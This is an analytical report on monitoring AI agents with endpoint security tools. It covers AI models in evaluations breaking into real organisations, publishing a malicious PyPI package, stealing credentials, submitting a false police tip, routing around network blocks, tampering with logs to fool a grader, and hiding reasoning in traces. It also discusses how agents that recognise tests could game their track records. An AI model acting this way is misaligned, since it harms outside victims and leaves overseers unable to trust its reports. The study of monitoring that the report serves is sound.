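Stopping the processes was still worthwhile, but it was only part of the response. On 20 July, OpenAI blocked ExploitGym from starting, disabled 311 package repositories that the agents had used for messages, and removed 22 administrator accounts they had created. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family. Six days later, they found another version of the model and shut that down too.

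### Incidents discovered months later

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. The review began on 23 July, and by the next day Anthropic had identified three incidents, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the break-in.

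According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the machines were online because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. OpenAI's staff had received alerts and misjudged them. At Anthropic, the evidence was in transcripts that nobody had examined closely enough, and the company acknowledges that monitoring the runs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

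In a September follow-up to its July review, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. It had happened in January, and the company found it in August in transcripts that the first search had missed. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated filter selected 9.2 million of these for Claude to review, and the search found no further cases of similar severity.

In one of the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's automated security systems removed it after about an hour, without anyone knowing who was responsible. The removal did not depend on whether the publisher was a criminal or a badly configured test. Before it was removed, the package ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used.

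Anthropic changed its mind about the cause of the incidents even though it had complete transcripts and access to the models. In July it considered them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told they were in a simulation and wrote as though they believed it. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It attributed the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing, and partly to recklessness.

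The researchers tested this by restarting the models from points in the transcripts and editing the evidence available to them. When they made it clearer to Mythos 5 that its targets were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7, which caused another of the incidents, had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was part of the exercise. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it was much less likely to go ahead. The victims' security teams could not have learned of this difference between the models from their own telemetry.

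Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that had no solution within its permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is unsure how well such simulations predict behaviour on real systems.

A mistaken belief about internet access can't explain every case. The UK AI Security Institute ran a security test in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of the 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

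Models also overstep in less hostile tasks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes models that used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got round limits on their own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says their impact was minimal.

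One of the forms was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the job of inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on 18 July it submitted a false tip claiming it might have information about a case. The tip was marked as spam in the website's records and never reached investigators. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later.

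Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. An endpoint sensor would probably have recorded only an ordinary visit to a public website, because the harm was in what the model wrote.

### Reasoning about monitors, persistence and misplaced trust

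None of the three explanations for the accountant's upload requires the agent to know about a monitor. In the real incidents, some agents reasoned about being observed, though the observer was rarely a security product.

The clearest example is ExploitGym's automatic scorer. After reading the paper that describes the evaluation, agents wrongly concluded that the scorer would fail them if they had obviously cheated. They spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate, and some tampered with logs. According to Greenblatt, agents most often said they joined the attack on Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Their beliefs about an observer were therefore among the causes of the intrusion. The investigators found that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to thwart human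 reviewers.

There is much less evidence that the agents were trying to avoid OpenAI's security sensors. They set off an alert with a port sweep and overloaded a shared service until it failed, which a process trying to go unnoticed would probably avoid. The 956 secrets they read included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool, which could have been serious. But the agents read these credentials along with hundreds of unrelated secrets, and OpenAI doesn't report that they used them to interfere with the tool.

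On 9 July, OpenAI's network controls blocked one agent from reaching the internet, and the agent found another way out. By itself this shows persistence, like Codex's repeated attempts to download Python, although the consequences were far worse. Most of the behaviour Anthropic disclosed in October was also persistence. Fortune quotes the company's definition, in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task. The false tip doesn't clearly fit even that definition, because the instructions had left the model free to submit forms.

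Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in the four break-ins it examined. But Mythos 5 was later more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. This suggests that an observer can affect how a model describes its actions, but it doesn't show that an observer affected the break-in.

A model can also mislead a monitor unintentionally. Anthropic tested whether several of its monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

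Misplaced trust was also common among the people involved. OpenAI's on-call staff appear to have trusted activity that came from an authorised evaluation, and Anthropic trusted that its test machines were offline. Such mistakes are easier to correct when agents are persistent but not secretive, because anyone who checks the records can see what the agents did. An agent that tried as hard to deceive a security sensor as these agents tried to deceive a scorer would be a harder problem.

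## Can a monitor rely on records the process itself produces?

OpenAI and Anthropic could reconstruct their models' break-ins because they had transcripts of what the agents read, wrote and did. An EDR product normally has no such transcript. Adding one would help an analyst choose between the three explanations for the accountant's upload, but much of the text in it would come from the process under investigation.

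### Anderson's three requirements

In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson described a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use a file, device or other resource against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson required that programs be unable to tamper with the mechanism that does the checking, that it run on every access, and that it be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

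An EDR sensor comes closest to meeting the requirement about tampering, because part of it often runs in the kernel. A program with administrator rights can still threaten it, and an AI agent on a developer's laptop may inherit those rights from its user. The agent may also gain further rights, as some agents did during the Hugging Face incident when they took full control of the machines hosting their test environments.

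The sensor does worse on the requirement that a monitor run on every access. Anderson's monitor allows or blocks each access before it happens, whereas EDR blocks some actions in advance but mostly records events and analyses them afterwards. Defender's sensor also leaves out some repeated events, and no endpoint sensor records what an agent does on a provider's servers.

EDR products are far too large to verify. Vendors also update them constantly, and part of the detection logic runs in a cloud service that customers can't inspect. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 shows how hard it is to test even a single change.

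The comparison is slightly unfair because vendors designed EDR to detect attacks, not to enforce every permission. But even a perfect reference monitor would have let the accountant's agent send totals.csv to a stranger, because it checks whether the user is allowed to read the file and open a connection, and the accountant is allowed to do both.

### The same write for two reasons

Suppose the accountant keeps suppliers' bank details in a file named suppliers.csv, and the agent changes one account number. The accountant may have asked for the change after speaking to the supplier, or the agent may have followed an instruction in a fraudulent invoice. In both cases the same chain of processes writes the same bytes to the same place, so the new file's hash is also the same.

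Whether an agent's actions are legitimate can depend on the text the model received, so a monitor needs some of the agent's own material, such as the user's request, the documents the agent read and the tool calls the model returned. Li and colleagues, who built Uber's ADR system, give the example of a user who asks for a summary of a ticket in a project tracker. If the agent then reads private access keys and contacts an outside server, a monitor that has the request can detect that these actions don't fit it.

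### Copying the conversation with the model

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that collects this material without the agent's cooperation. The monitor runs on Linux and uses eBPF, which runs small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. It collects kernel events, such as process starts, file accesses and network connections, but only from the agent and its descendant processes. It also collects the conversation between the harness and the model, which is encrypted on the network, by copying it inside the harness's process before encryption or after decryption.

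AgentSight then has to match events to the model replies that caused them. It uses three clues: whether the event came from the harness or one of its descendant processes, whether it followed the reply within a fraction of a second, and whether a file name, address or command in the reply also appears in the event. For suppliers.csv, it could link the write to the reply that caused it, and that reply to the invoice text the harness had sent to the model.

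A second language model reads the combined record and looks for actions that don't fit the agent's task. Zheng and colleagues tried this on a coding agent that had to build a program. The project's documentation led to a web page with a hidden instruction to send a system file to an outside server, and the agent obeyed. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model identified the attack with high confidence. The researchers did not report a detection rate or false positive rate, so the trial shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

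The AgentSight paper measured how much the monitor slows an agent down by running Claude Code on three tasks, each three times with the monitor and three times without it.

| Task | Time without AgentSight | Time with AgentSight | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

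The average overhead was 2.9 per cent, which most organisations could probably accept. The second model's analysis runs separately and adds its own cost.

Zheng and colleagues overstate AgentSight's resistance to tampering when they call the places where it observes the agent "tamper-proof boundaries". An ordinary process can't easily alter the kernel events AgentSight records, but a process that controls the kernel could. The record of the conversation between the harness and the model is even less independent of the agent, because AgentSight copies it from inside the harness, and the harness and the model produce its content. But AgentSight copies the text as it passes, so editing the agent's files later doesn't change the copy.

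### Reading the agent's own files

Uber collects similar material in a simpler way. Coding agents such as Cursor, Cline and Claude Code save each session's history in files on the user's machine. Once an hour, ADR's sensor reads these files and reassembles the sessions, including the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls with their arguments and results. It also records which tools and software packages the agent had available. Each run takes 0.18 seconds on average. Li and colleagues considered sending the agents' traffic through a gateway instead, but this would have required changes to the agents' software and captured less context.

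ADR's detector has two stages. In the first, a language model quickly checks each session and clears those that look harmless. In the second, another model investigates the rest, and can look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policy.

When Li and colleagues wrote their paper, Uber had been using ADR for more than ten months. ADR had reached over 7,200 machines and was processing over 10,000 sessions a day. It had found hundreds of passwords, keys and other credentials that had accidentally left the company's network. Because ADR works from files it collects hourly, many of these credentials were already exposed by the time it reported them. Uber therefore added a hook that scans prompts before the agent receives them. Of the 212 credentials the hook flagged, 206 were real.

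Li and colleagues tested ADR on a benchmark they built of 302 tasks, 42 of them attacks and 260 harmless. ADR detected 28 of the attacks, or 67 per cent, and flagged none of the harmless tasks. Three other detectors each found 8 to 17 attacks and flagged 30 to 40 harmless tasks. ADR was weakest on attacks that abused an agent's permissions, finding one of five. When the researchers removed the quick check and sent every task to the second model, ADR detected about 80 per cent of attacks but also flagged two harmless tasks. The quick check had therefore been clearing some attacks, even though it was instructed to pass on anything doubtful.

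### What no false positives in 260 tasks can show

A detector can flag none of 260 harmless tasks and still have a false positive rate above zero. If it wrongly flags a share f of harmless tasks, and the tasks are independent, the probability that it flags none of them is

(1 − f)²⁶⁰.

This probability falls to 5 per cent when f is about 1.15 per cent, so ADR's result is compatible with a false positive rate of up to that figure by the usual 95 per cent standard. (Dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives almost the same answer.) At that rate, 10,000 harmless sessions would produce about 115 false alerts, and Uber has that many sessions every day.

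The true rate could be much lower, but a test of this size can't show that. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, ADR would have to clear about 30,000 harmless tasks without a mistake. The calculation is also valid only if the tasks resemble real work. The researchers used GPT-4 to write some of the harmless tasks, but Uber's false alarms in practice came largely from complicated sessions, such as those analysing large codebases.

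Other results suggest that the rate isn't zero. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, ADR detected all 38 attacks but also flagged 3 of 55 harmless tasks, or 5.5 per cent. Uber's analysts judged 49 per cent of the alerts they reviewed to be false positives and 34 per cent to be real problems, most often exposed credentials. The other 17 per cent correctly detected activity that wasn't malicious, mainly the company's own security tests. This is a good ratio for a security product because real attacks are so rare, but these percentages don't give a false positive rate without the total number of alerts.

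### The trade-off between intent and independence

The session files that ADR reads belong to the user's account, and the agent normally runs with that account's permissions. An agent could therefore change the record of its own session before the sensor collects it. None of the 17 attack techniques in Uber's benchmark involves changing these records, so the 67 per cent detection rate applies to agents whose records are intact.

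| Record | What produces it | What it can show about the reason for an action |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel events | The operating system | Almost nothing |
| Copied model traffic | The harness and the model provider, with a separate copy for the monitor | The request, the documents sent to the model, the tool calls, and any reasoning the provider returns |
| Session files | The harness, on the user's disk | Much the same, organised by session |
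| Reasoning trace | The model | The model's own account of why it acted |

The more a record contains about a process's intent, the more it depends on that process. A better kernel sensor would not remove this trade-off, because a program writing a file has to give the kernel the file's identity and the data to write, but never a reason for writing it.

The process may be able to alter a record after it has been stored, or may have put misleading information in it to begin with. Defenders can greatly reduce the risk of alteration by quickly copying records to a place the process can't reach.

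OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident found that the models involved sometimes tried to erase or alter their outputs or message logs so that an automated grader would not detect their cheating. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate the record of the models' tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors saw. This is most likely because OpenAI kept those logs outside the agents' reach. However, a successful attempt would have been harder to observe, so this is weaker evidence than a test designed to measure tampering. ADR's session files are less protected because they stay on the user's disk for up to an hour before collection.

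A monitor with both kinds of record can also compare them. If the kernel recorded a change to suppliers.csv and the session file contains no tool call that could have caused it, the session file is incomplete or someone has altered it, and an analyst should find out which. But this comparison can check only actions. If the agent wrote in its reasoning that the accountant asked for the change, the kernel has no record that could confirm or contradict that claim. An analyst would need the accountant's original request, preferably from a copy stored off the machine before the agent started work.

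### Reasoning traces as telemetry

Reasoning traces can reveal a plan before the agent carries it out. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* explains that monitoring these traces can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The advantage is greatest when a harmful action looks like an honest mistake. For example, if a model deliberately does poor work on a safety test, its actions may be the same as those of a model that found the test too hard.

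The models in the Hugging Face incident wrote very explicitly in their traces about trying to deceive the grader. OpenAI estimates that its current trace monitoring would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The company responsible made this estimate in hindsight, but it is plausible given how openly the models wrote. OpenAI has since extended trace monitoring to the training and evaluation of its most advanced models, and is also adding sensors to the machines themselves.

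A trace is still an incomplete record, and the company running the agent may not receive all of it. *Beyond Training*, a 2026 review of ways to govern AI systems in use, notes that OpenAI deliberately gives customers only a summary of its reasoning models' traces, for safety. The review treats access to raw or summarised reasoning as how products currently offer this kind of oversight. A sensor that reads local files or copies traffic can collect only what the provider sends.

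Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* that summarising reasoning may remove hesitation and changes of mind, which a monitor might need, and make the reasoning appear more coherent than it was.

The model may also not need to write much down. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could complete many more tasks than earlier models when it wasn't allowed to reason in text. Results from the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of tasks a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. For such tasks, a monitor could examine only the model's actions.

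Even a long and readable trace may not describe how the model reached its answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish three ways this can happen, each of which needs its own test:

- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification for it. Researchers can test for this by adding a hint that changes the answer and checking whether the trace mentions the hint.
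- Writing the text helps the model compute the answer, but the words don't describe the computation. Researchers can alter the trace and see whether performance changes as expected.
- The model hides information in its choice of words. Researchers can paraphrase the trace and see whether the model then does worse.

OpenAI found no evidence that Astra could hide necessary reasoning inside unrelated text. But in two sets of tests, Astra's answers shifted when OpenAI changed the task, and the reasons in its trace seemed unrelated to the change. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), which tested models on school mathematics, found that correct answers often came with invalid reasoning, especially on harder problems. A model may need its trace to solve a problem and still write a wrong derivation.

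### A monitor can misread a good record

Li, Ma and colleagues also tested whether a monitor could judge a trace correctly when it had all the relevant information. They asked an AI model to look for security flaws in code, and a jury of three other models rated each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the trace, the model's answer and a reference answer.

The jury's ratings matched a human expert's on all the required points in 42 per cent of 59 cases. Always choosing the most common rating would have matched the expert's in 53 per cent. Across three models' work, the jury rated only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. In one case, all three jurors accepted a claim that a program could write past the end of its memory, although the functions involved couldn't behave as the claim required. Two human experts with the same information agreed moderately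 well, so the task was difficult but not hopeless.

In a second study, the researchers gave models misleading hints attributed to an authority. A monitor reading the traces correctly identified which answers had changed because of the hints. But a simple rule based only on the final answers did equally well, so the experiment didn't show that the traces had helped. A vendor that advertises trace monitoring should therefore show that trace monitoring catches what a monitor of actions alone would miss.

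The jury had no reason to expect deception, and neither study involved an agent trying to conceal anything. The studies used fairly small open models, and a stronger monitor might do better. But a security team that buys a product like ADR relies on the monitor's judgement as well as the records.

### How training can teach concealment

Penalising a model for what it writes in its trace can teach it to write less about cheating instead of cheating less, because leaving out a sentence may be easier than giving up a method that works.

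*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarises several experiments in which models wrote traces that concealed their reasoning or behaviour. When researchers penalised bad reasoning, models kept exploiting flaws in their tasks but wrote harmless-looking traces. Penalising particular words led models to encode their reasoning. In a third experiment, models trained only on documents describing a monitor learned to leave their misbehaviour out of their traces. This last result matters for endpoints because many security products are publicly documented, although the experiment involved a monitor of reasoning, not an EDR sensor.

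Laboratories know about this risk and have still trained on traces by accident. While investigating the misconfigurations behind its own accident, Anthropic found other problems caused by messy code that had built up. In April 2026 it stopped all changes to its main training environments for about a month to rebuild the software, add safeguards against a repeat and recheck the environments. During the freeze it flagged over 10 per cent of them for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat.

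Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that this happened to Claude Mythos Preview in around 8 per cent of training episodes. It counts this as at least the second independent incident of the kind at Anthropic, and argues that it significantly reduces confidence that the model's chain of thought would reveal an intention to misbehave. The 8 per cent figure measures how often the model was exposed to this training, but doesn't show how much it learned to conceal, if anything.

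OpenAI made a similar mistake with several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear reduction in how well monitors could use the models' traces, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80 per cent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

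The same problem can arise when a company adds a security monitor to training. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic built a classifier to detect models trying to escape their test environments. Anthropic modified the version it uses in training so that models would have no incentive to learn to evade it.

### How far traces can be trusted now

Confidence in reasoning traces has fallen during 2026. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* presented this difficulty as reassuring for safety. By September, Astra could follow most instructions about what to write in traces of moderate length. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not directly train Astra on its traces to any significant extent, so avoiding that mistake may not be enough to keep traces informative. The company is still investigating what caused the change.

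The trend varies between developers. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic found slightly more control in Claude Mythos 5.1 than in Mythos Preview, while Google DeepMind found no increase in Gemini 4 Argon over Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for trace length. Google DeepMind still described Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, although it considered Argon's traces readable and informative. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish five measures: outside access to traces, their readability, their faithfulness, the monitor's detection rate, and how much traces add to monitoring actions. At least one of the three companies has reported each measure, but none has reported all five, and the results are hard to compare because their tests differ.

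An analyst can conclude less from a clean trace, one with no incriminating text, if harmful sessions often produce clean traces too. Suppose harmless sessions almost never contain incriminating text. If 90 per cent of harmful sessions do, a clean trace reduces the odds that a session is harmful by a factor of ten. If only 30 per cent do, it reduces the odds by less than a third. These percentages are invented, but OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its traces, so a clean trace from Astra is weaker evidence that a session is harmless. An incriminating trace is still a good reason to investigate.

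In OpenAI's tests of Astra where nobody had asked the model to hide anything, monitors that could read its traces did substantially better than monitors that saw only its actions. When OpenAI told Astra to carry out sabotage secretly, monitors that could see its actions did significantly better than those that saw only its traces. The trace may therefore be the best evidence a security team can get when an agent oversteps openly, as most of those in the summer's incidents did, but the team will depend more on records the agent didn't write if it is trying to hide something.

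## What does good behaviour under observation show?

A security team that can't fully trust an agent's account of its actions may rely on the agent's track record instead. If the accountant's agent has worked for three months without an incident, the team will probably give it more access. Companies similarly choose endpoint products partly by their results in public tests. The best-known of these tests shows how a good record can be real and still be a poor guide to performance under other conditions.

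### How MITRE tests endpoint products

MITRE, the US non-profit behind the ATT&CK catalogue, runs its ATT&CK Evaluations every year, and vendors enter voluntarily. Trifiletti's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the preparation. Analysts choose a known attacker group and reconstruct its methods from public reports and malware samples. Another team builds the tools and turns the methods into a complete break-in on a mock company network, designing each step to cause activity that defenders could observe. A third team works out what a good product should detect.

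MITRE (2025) published the latest available results that December. The round imitated attacks by Scattered Spider, a criminal group that tricks staff into giving up their credentials, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. The two attacks had 16 steps, divided into 90 sub-steps. According to Sophos, one of the 11 participants, MITRE rates each sub-step by whether the product raised an alert and how much the alert explained. Ratings for alerts range from only marking the activity as suspicious to identifying the specific ATT&CK technique.

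Sophos reported alerts for all 90 sub-steps, 86 of them with the highest rating. According to a footnote, these figures come from the "Configuration Change" run. ESET, another participant, says vendors could adjust their products after a first run. This is reasonable to test, since security teams also adjust their products, but an organisation under attack doesn't get a second try at detecting the same break-in.

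Other vendors also advertised perfect results. After the previous round, Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research company Forrester, warned against trusting such claims. SecurityWeek's *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations* (2025) quotes Mellen as saying that a vendor claiming 100 per cent is probably showing only favourable results, using settings that would be unrealistic in a real company, or treating the test as a competition.

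MITRE also tests whether products leave harmless activity alone. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* reports that products from Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos blocked some of it in 2025. MITRE dropped another test, about an attacker changing the trust settings of an identity system, because the malicious changes were too hard to distinguish from ordinary administration, a problem that real security teams still have to deal with.

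### Vendors prepare for the test

MITRE names the threat before its evaluation, and Techzine's *Why did so many security vendors abandon MITRE's stresstest?* (2025) compares the evaluation to an open-book exam. Techzine reports that some vendors in the 2024 round chose settings that matched the scoring criteria but would have overwhelmed a real security team with alerts. MITRE's William Booth told CyberScoop, in remarks MITRE republished, that some products in that round had higher false positive rates than detection rates. For 2025, MITRE changed the scoring to favour fewer, more informative alerts.

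The average detection score was about 75 per cent in 2022, 73 per cent in 2023 and almost 100 per cent in 2025. The products may have improved, but the attacks were different each year and many of the weaker participants had left. Charles Clancy, MITRE's chief technology officer, says the evaluation isn't meant for comparing one year with another.

Participation in MITRE's evaluations fell from about 30 vendors in 2023 to 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft, SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks all withdrew before the 2025 round, saying they wanted to focus on product development. Clancy concedes in Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025) that MITRE may have made the test too hard that year. That is difficult to reconcile with an average near 100 per cent, unless the vendors who stayed were unusually well prepared. An engineering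 director at CrowdStrike, which did take part, said the evaluations had become "vendor theater".

The security company Field Effect (2026) announced in May that it would take part in the 2026 round without adjusting its product for the scenario. Several large vendors have joined PIVOT, a new test by the British company SE Labs, whose staff imitate known attack groups and follow each attack to its end. Poireault (2026) reports in *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program* that SE Labs expects to publish the results in January 2027.

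### An opponent with a fixed plan

MITRE's method makes the test repeatable. Every product faces the same attack, so differences in results reflect differences between the products. But the results apply only to the versions of each step that MITRE chose. A product that detects those versions scores 100 per cent even if it would miss every other version.

An adaptive opponent can look for the other versions. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, reports that two OpenAI models broke into a simulated company network on their own, although the UK AI Security Institute had hardened it and planted no route for them to find. The Hacker News' *CISA Red Team Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs, One Detected Nothing* (2026) reports that authorised attackers from the US cybersecurity agency CISA gained control of the central account systems of two critical infrastructure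 organisations, and that only one organisation's security staff detected and contained the initial intrusion. Neither exercise gives a detection rate for an EDR product, but in both the attackers had to find a way in, so the defenders could not prepare for a published plan.

Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) reports that attackers have used AI agents to practise against endpoint products, although the evidence did not fully support the agents' claims of success.

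### A product that changes during the test

Rehearsals and evaluations are both more informative if the product responds the same way each time. Prinos and Brush found that Microsoft's Defender XDR responded inconsistently. Their study, published in June 2026, tested defence agents, which are language models that choose security settings. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller security model from Cisco each chose Defender policies for the laboratory network, an automated penetration tester attacked it, and the models used the results to choose again. The researchers ran 20 attacks over nine days.

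On 18 May, before either model had added any policies, Defender's automatic response blocked the attacker's accounts 111 times. On 20 May, with the same configuration, it blocked them 991 times and began using types of block that had not appeared in the earlier records. Alerts left over from previous attacks probably explain part of the increase, because the baseline counts fell to 2 and 71 after the researchers started clearing old alerts between runs. But one later attack still produced more than 900 blocks, although the model in that trial had not turned on any blocking policy.

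The automatic response was selective as well as variable, acting almost entirely against the first account the attacker used to move through the network.

The policies Claude chose accounted for 1.8 per cent of all blocks in its trials, and those the Cisco model chose for 0.7 per cent. Defender made nearly all the others on its own. Counting only total blocks would have credited the models with blocks that Defender made, and a change in Defender could have been mistaken for a helpful or harmful effect of a model's choices.

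The study tested one product on one small network against one attacker, which the researchers' own company sells. The attacker also varied its route between runs, which may explain some of the variation in the number of blocks. Still, a security team can't assume that a detection rate measured on Monday will be the same on Wednesday, even if nobody has changed the settings.

### How much a clean record is worth

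The makers of an endpoint product know when MITRE is testing it and can tune it for the test. An AI agent may also recognise a test, and if it behaves better when it does, its record, like the tuned product's results, can overstate how well it performs outside the test.

A calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the security team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the accountant's agent is unreliable, meaning that it would misuse files in 5 per cent of sessions when it thought nobody was watching. A reliable agent would never misuse them. The team watches 100 sessions closely and finds nothing wrong.

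Let a be the share of watched sessions that an unreliable agent recognises as watched, and suppose it always behaves well in those. The probability that it produces a clean record is then

(1 − 0.05(1 − a))¹⁰⁰.

| Watched sessions the agent recognises | Chance that an unreliable agent has a clean record | Chance that the agent is unreliable, given a clean record |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 0.07% |
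| Half | 8% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 61% | 6.3% |
| All | 100% | 10% |

A clean record lets the team reduce its estimate from 10 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent if the agent can't recognise any of the watched sessions. If it recognises all of them, the team has learned nothing about what the agent does at other times.

The formula assumes that the agent has a separate chance of recognising each session as a test. In practice, one cue, such as an invented company name that appears in every file, might give away the whole test. If there is a 90 per cent chance that the agent recognises every session and a 10 per cent chance that it recognises none, a clean record leaves a 9.1 per cent chance that the agent is unreliable. Another thousand sessions with the same company name would hardly change this, so the team would learn more from a few sessions that look different.

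Like Uber's benchmark, such a test is informative only if it resembles real work. If the process is adaptive, the test has to look like real work to the process as well as to the researcher.

Watching real work is usually better than staging a test, because the files, people and deadlines are real. But if an agent is never blocked during a new policy's audit period, observers can't see how it would respond to a block. This matters because some of the most worrying behaviour in the summer's incidents began when a control stopped an agent from finishing its task.

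An agent may behave worse when it thinks it is being tested. Some of the Claude models that broke into real systems thought those systems were part of a simulation, and believing nothing was at stake may have made them more willing to cause harm. Bad behaviour in an obviously artificial test can therefore also be a poor guide to behaviour in ordinary use.

### When observation deters

A defender may also be able to deter a process that reasons about its monitor. Ordinary malware carries on however high the risk of detection, but an agent that expects to be caught might decide that a violation isn't worth committing.

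Game theorists have studied this kind of decision since the 1960s, when governments wanted to know how to verify arms control agreements. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) surveys the models that followed, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether someone is obeying a rule they may gain from breaking. Under the usual definition, given in *Timely inspection and deterrence*, inspection succeeds when the person expects to gain less from breaking the rule than from obeying it.

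Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives the chance of detection this requires. Suppose an undetected violation gains the agent g, a detected one costs it b, and obeying the rule gains and costs nothing. If q is the chance of detection, a violation is worth, on average,

(1 − q)g − qb.

The agent's expected gain from violating the rule is zero when the chance of detection, q, equals g/(g + b). The agent expects to gain from a violation when q is lower and to lose when q is higher.

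If g is 1 and b is 9, the threshold is 10 per cent. A check that catches half of the violations it examines must then cover 20 per cent of sessions, because half of 20 per cent is 10 per cent. A check that catches a quarter must cover 40 per cent. One that catches fewer than a tenth would not deter the agent even if it covered every session.

A detector can therefore deter violations while missing most of them. Even one that misses four harmful sessions in five would be more than enough to deter an agent with these stakes, if it ran on every session.

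### Fare dodgers, false alarms and promises

Avenhaus applies a similar model to ticket inspections on Munich's public transport. In the model, dodging the fare stops saving money on average once the chance of inspection reaches the fare divided by the fine. Munich's figures roughly matched this formula. The model also predicted that inspectors would bring in as much as they cost, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that they brought in only about half. One of Avenhaus's explanations is that regular fare dodgers often recognise the inspectors before being checked.

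An agent that could recognise checked sessions would have the same advantage. If the team checks 20 per cent of sessions and catches half of the violations in them, the average chance of detection is 10 per cent. But if the agent knows which sessions are checked, it can follow the rule in those, where the chance of detection is 50 per cent, and break it in the rest, where the chance is zero. Checks can deter the agent only if it knows they happen but can't tell which sessions are checked.

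False alarms weaken deterrence, because they punish an agent that obeys. If an obedient agent suffers a false alarm with probability α, and each one costs it f, the threshold rises to

(g + αf) / (g + b).

If g is 1, b is 9, the false alarm rate is 5 per cent and each false alarm carries a loss of 4, the required chance of detection rises from 10 to 12 per cent. For the accountant's agent, a false alarm might block it from sending a legitimate file, and the more often that happens, the less it gains by following the rules.

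The inspector also has a credibility problem. If everyone obeys, inspections seem like a waste of money, but if the inspector stops checking, violations become worthwhile again. Avenhaus shows that an inspector who announces a checking policy in advance and reliably follows it can make obedience a stable outcome, even when there are false alarms. Software that checks sessions automatically can follow such a policy fairly easily, but a team of analysts with thousands of unread alerts may not be able to.

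### Does the model fit an AI agent?

The inspection game assumes that the person being inspected wants something, loses something when caught, and has a reasonable idea of the odds of being caught. Each assumption is doubtful for current agents.

An agent's aims depend on its training and on the text in its context, so they can change within a session. An agent that follows a prompt injection may be pursuing a stranger's aim without treating this as a violation. Avenhaus also considers unintentional violations, such as passengers who leave their monthly ticket at home, and finds that they make little difference to the fare model. Such violations could matter much more with agents, because a warning about detection doesn't deter an agent that thinks it is doing what it was asked.

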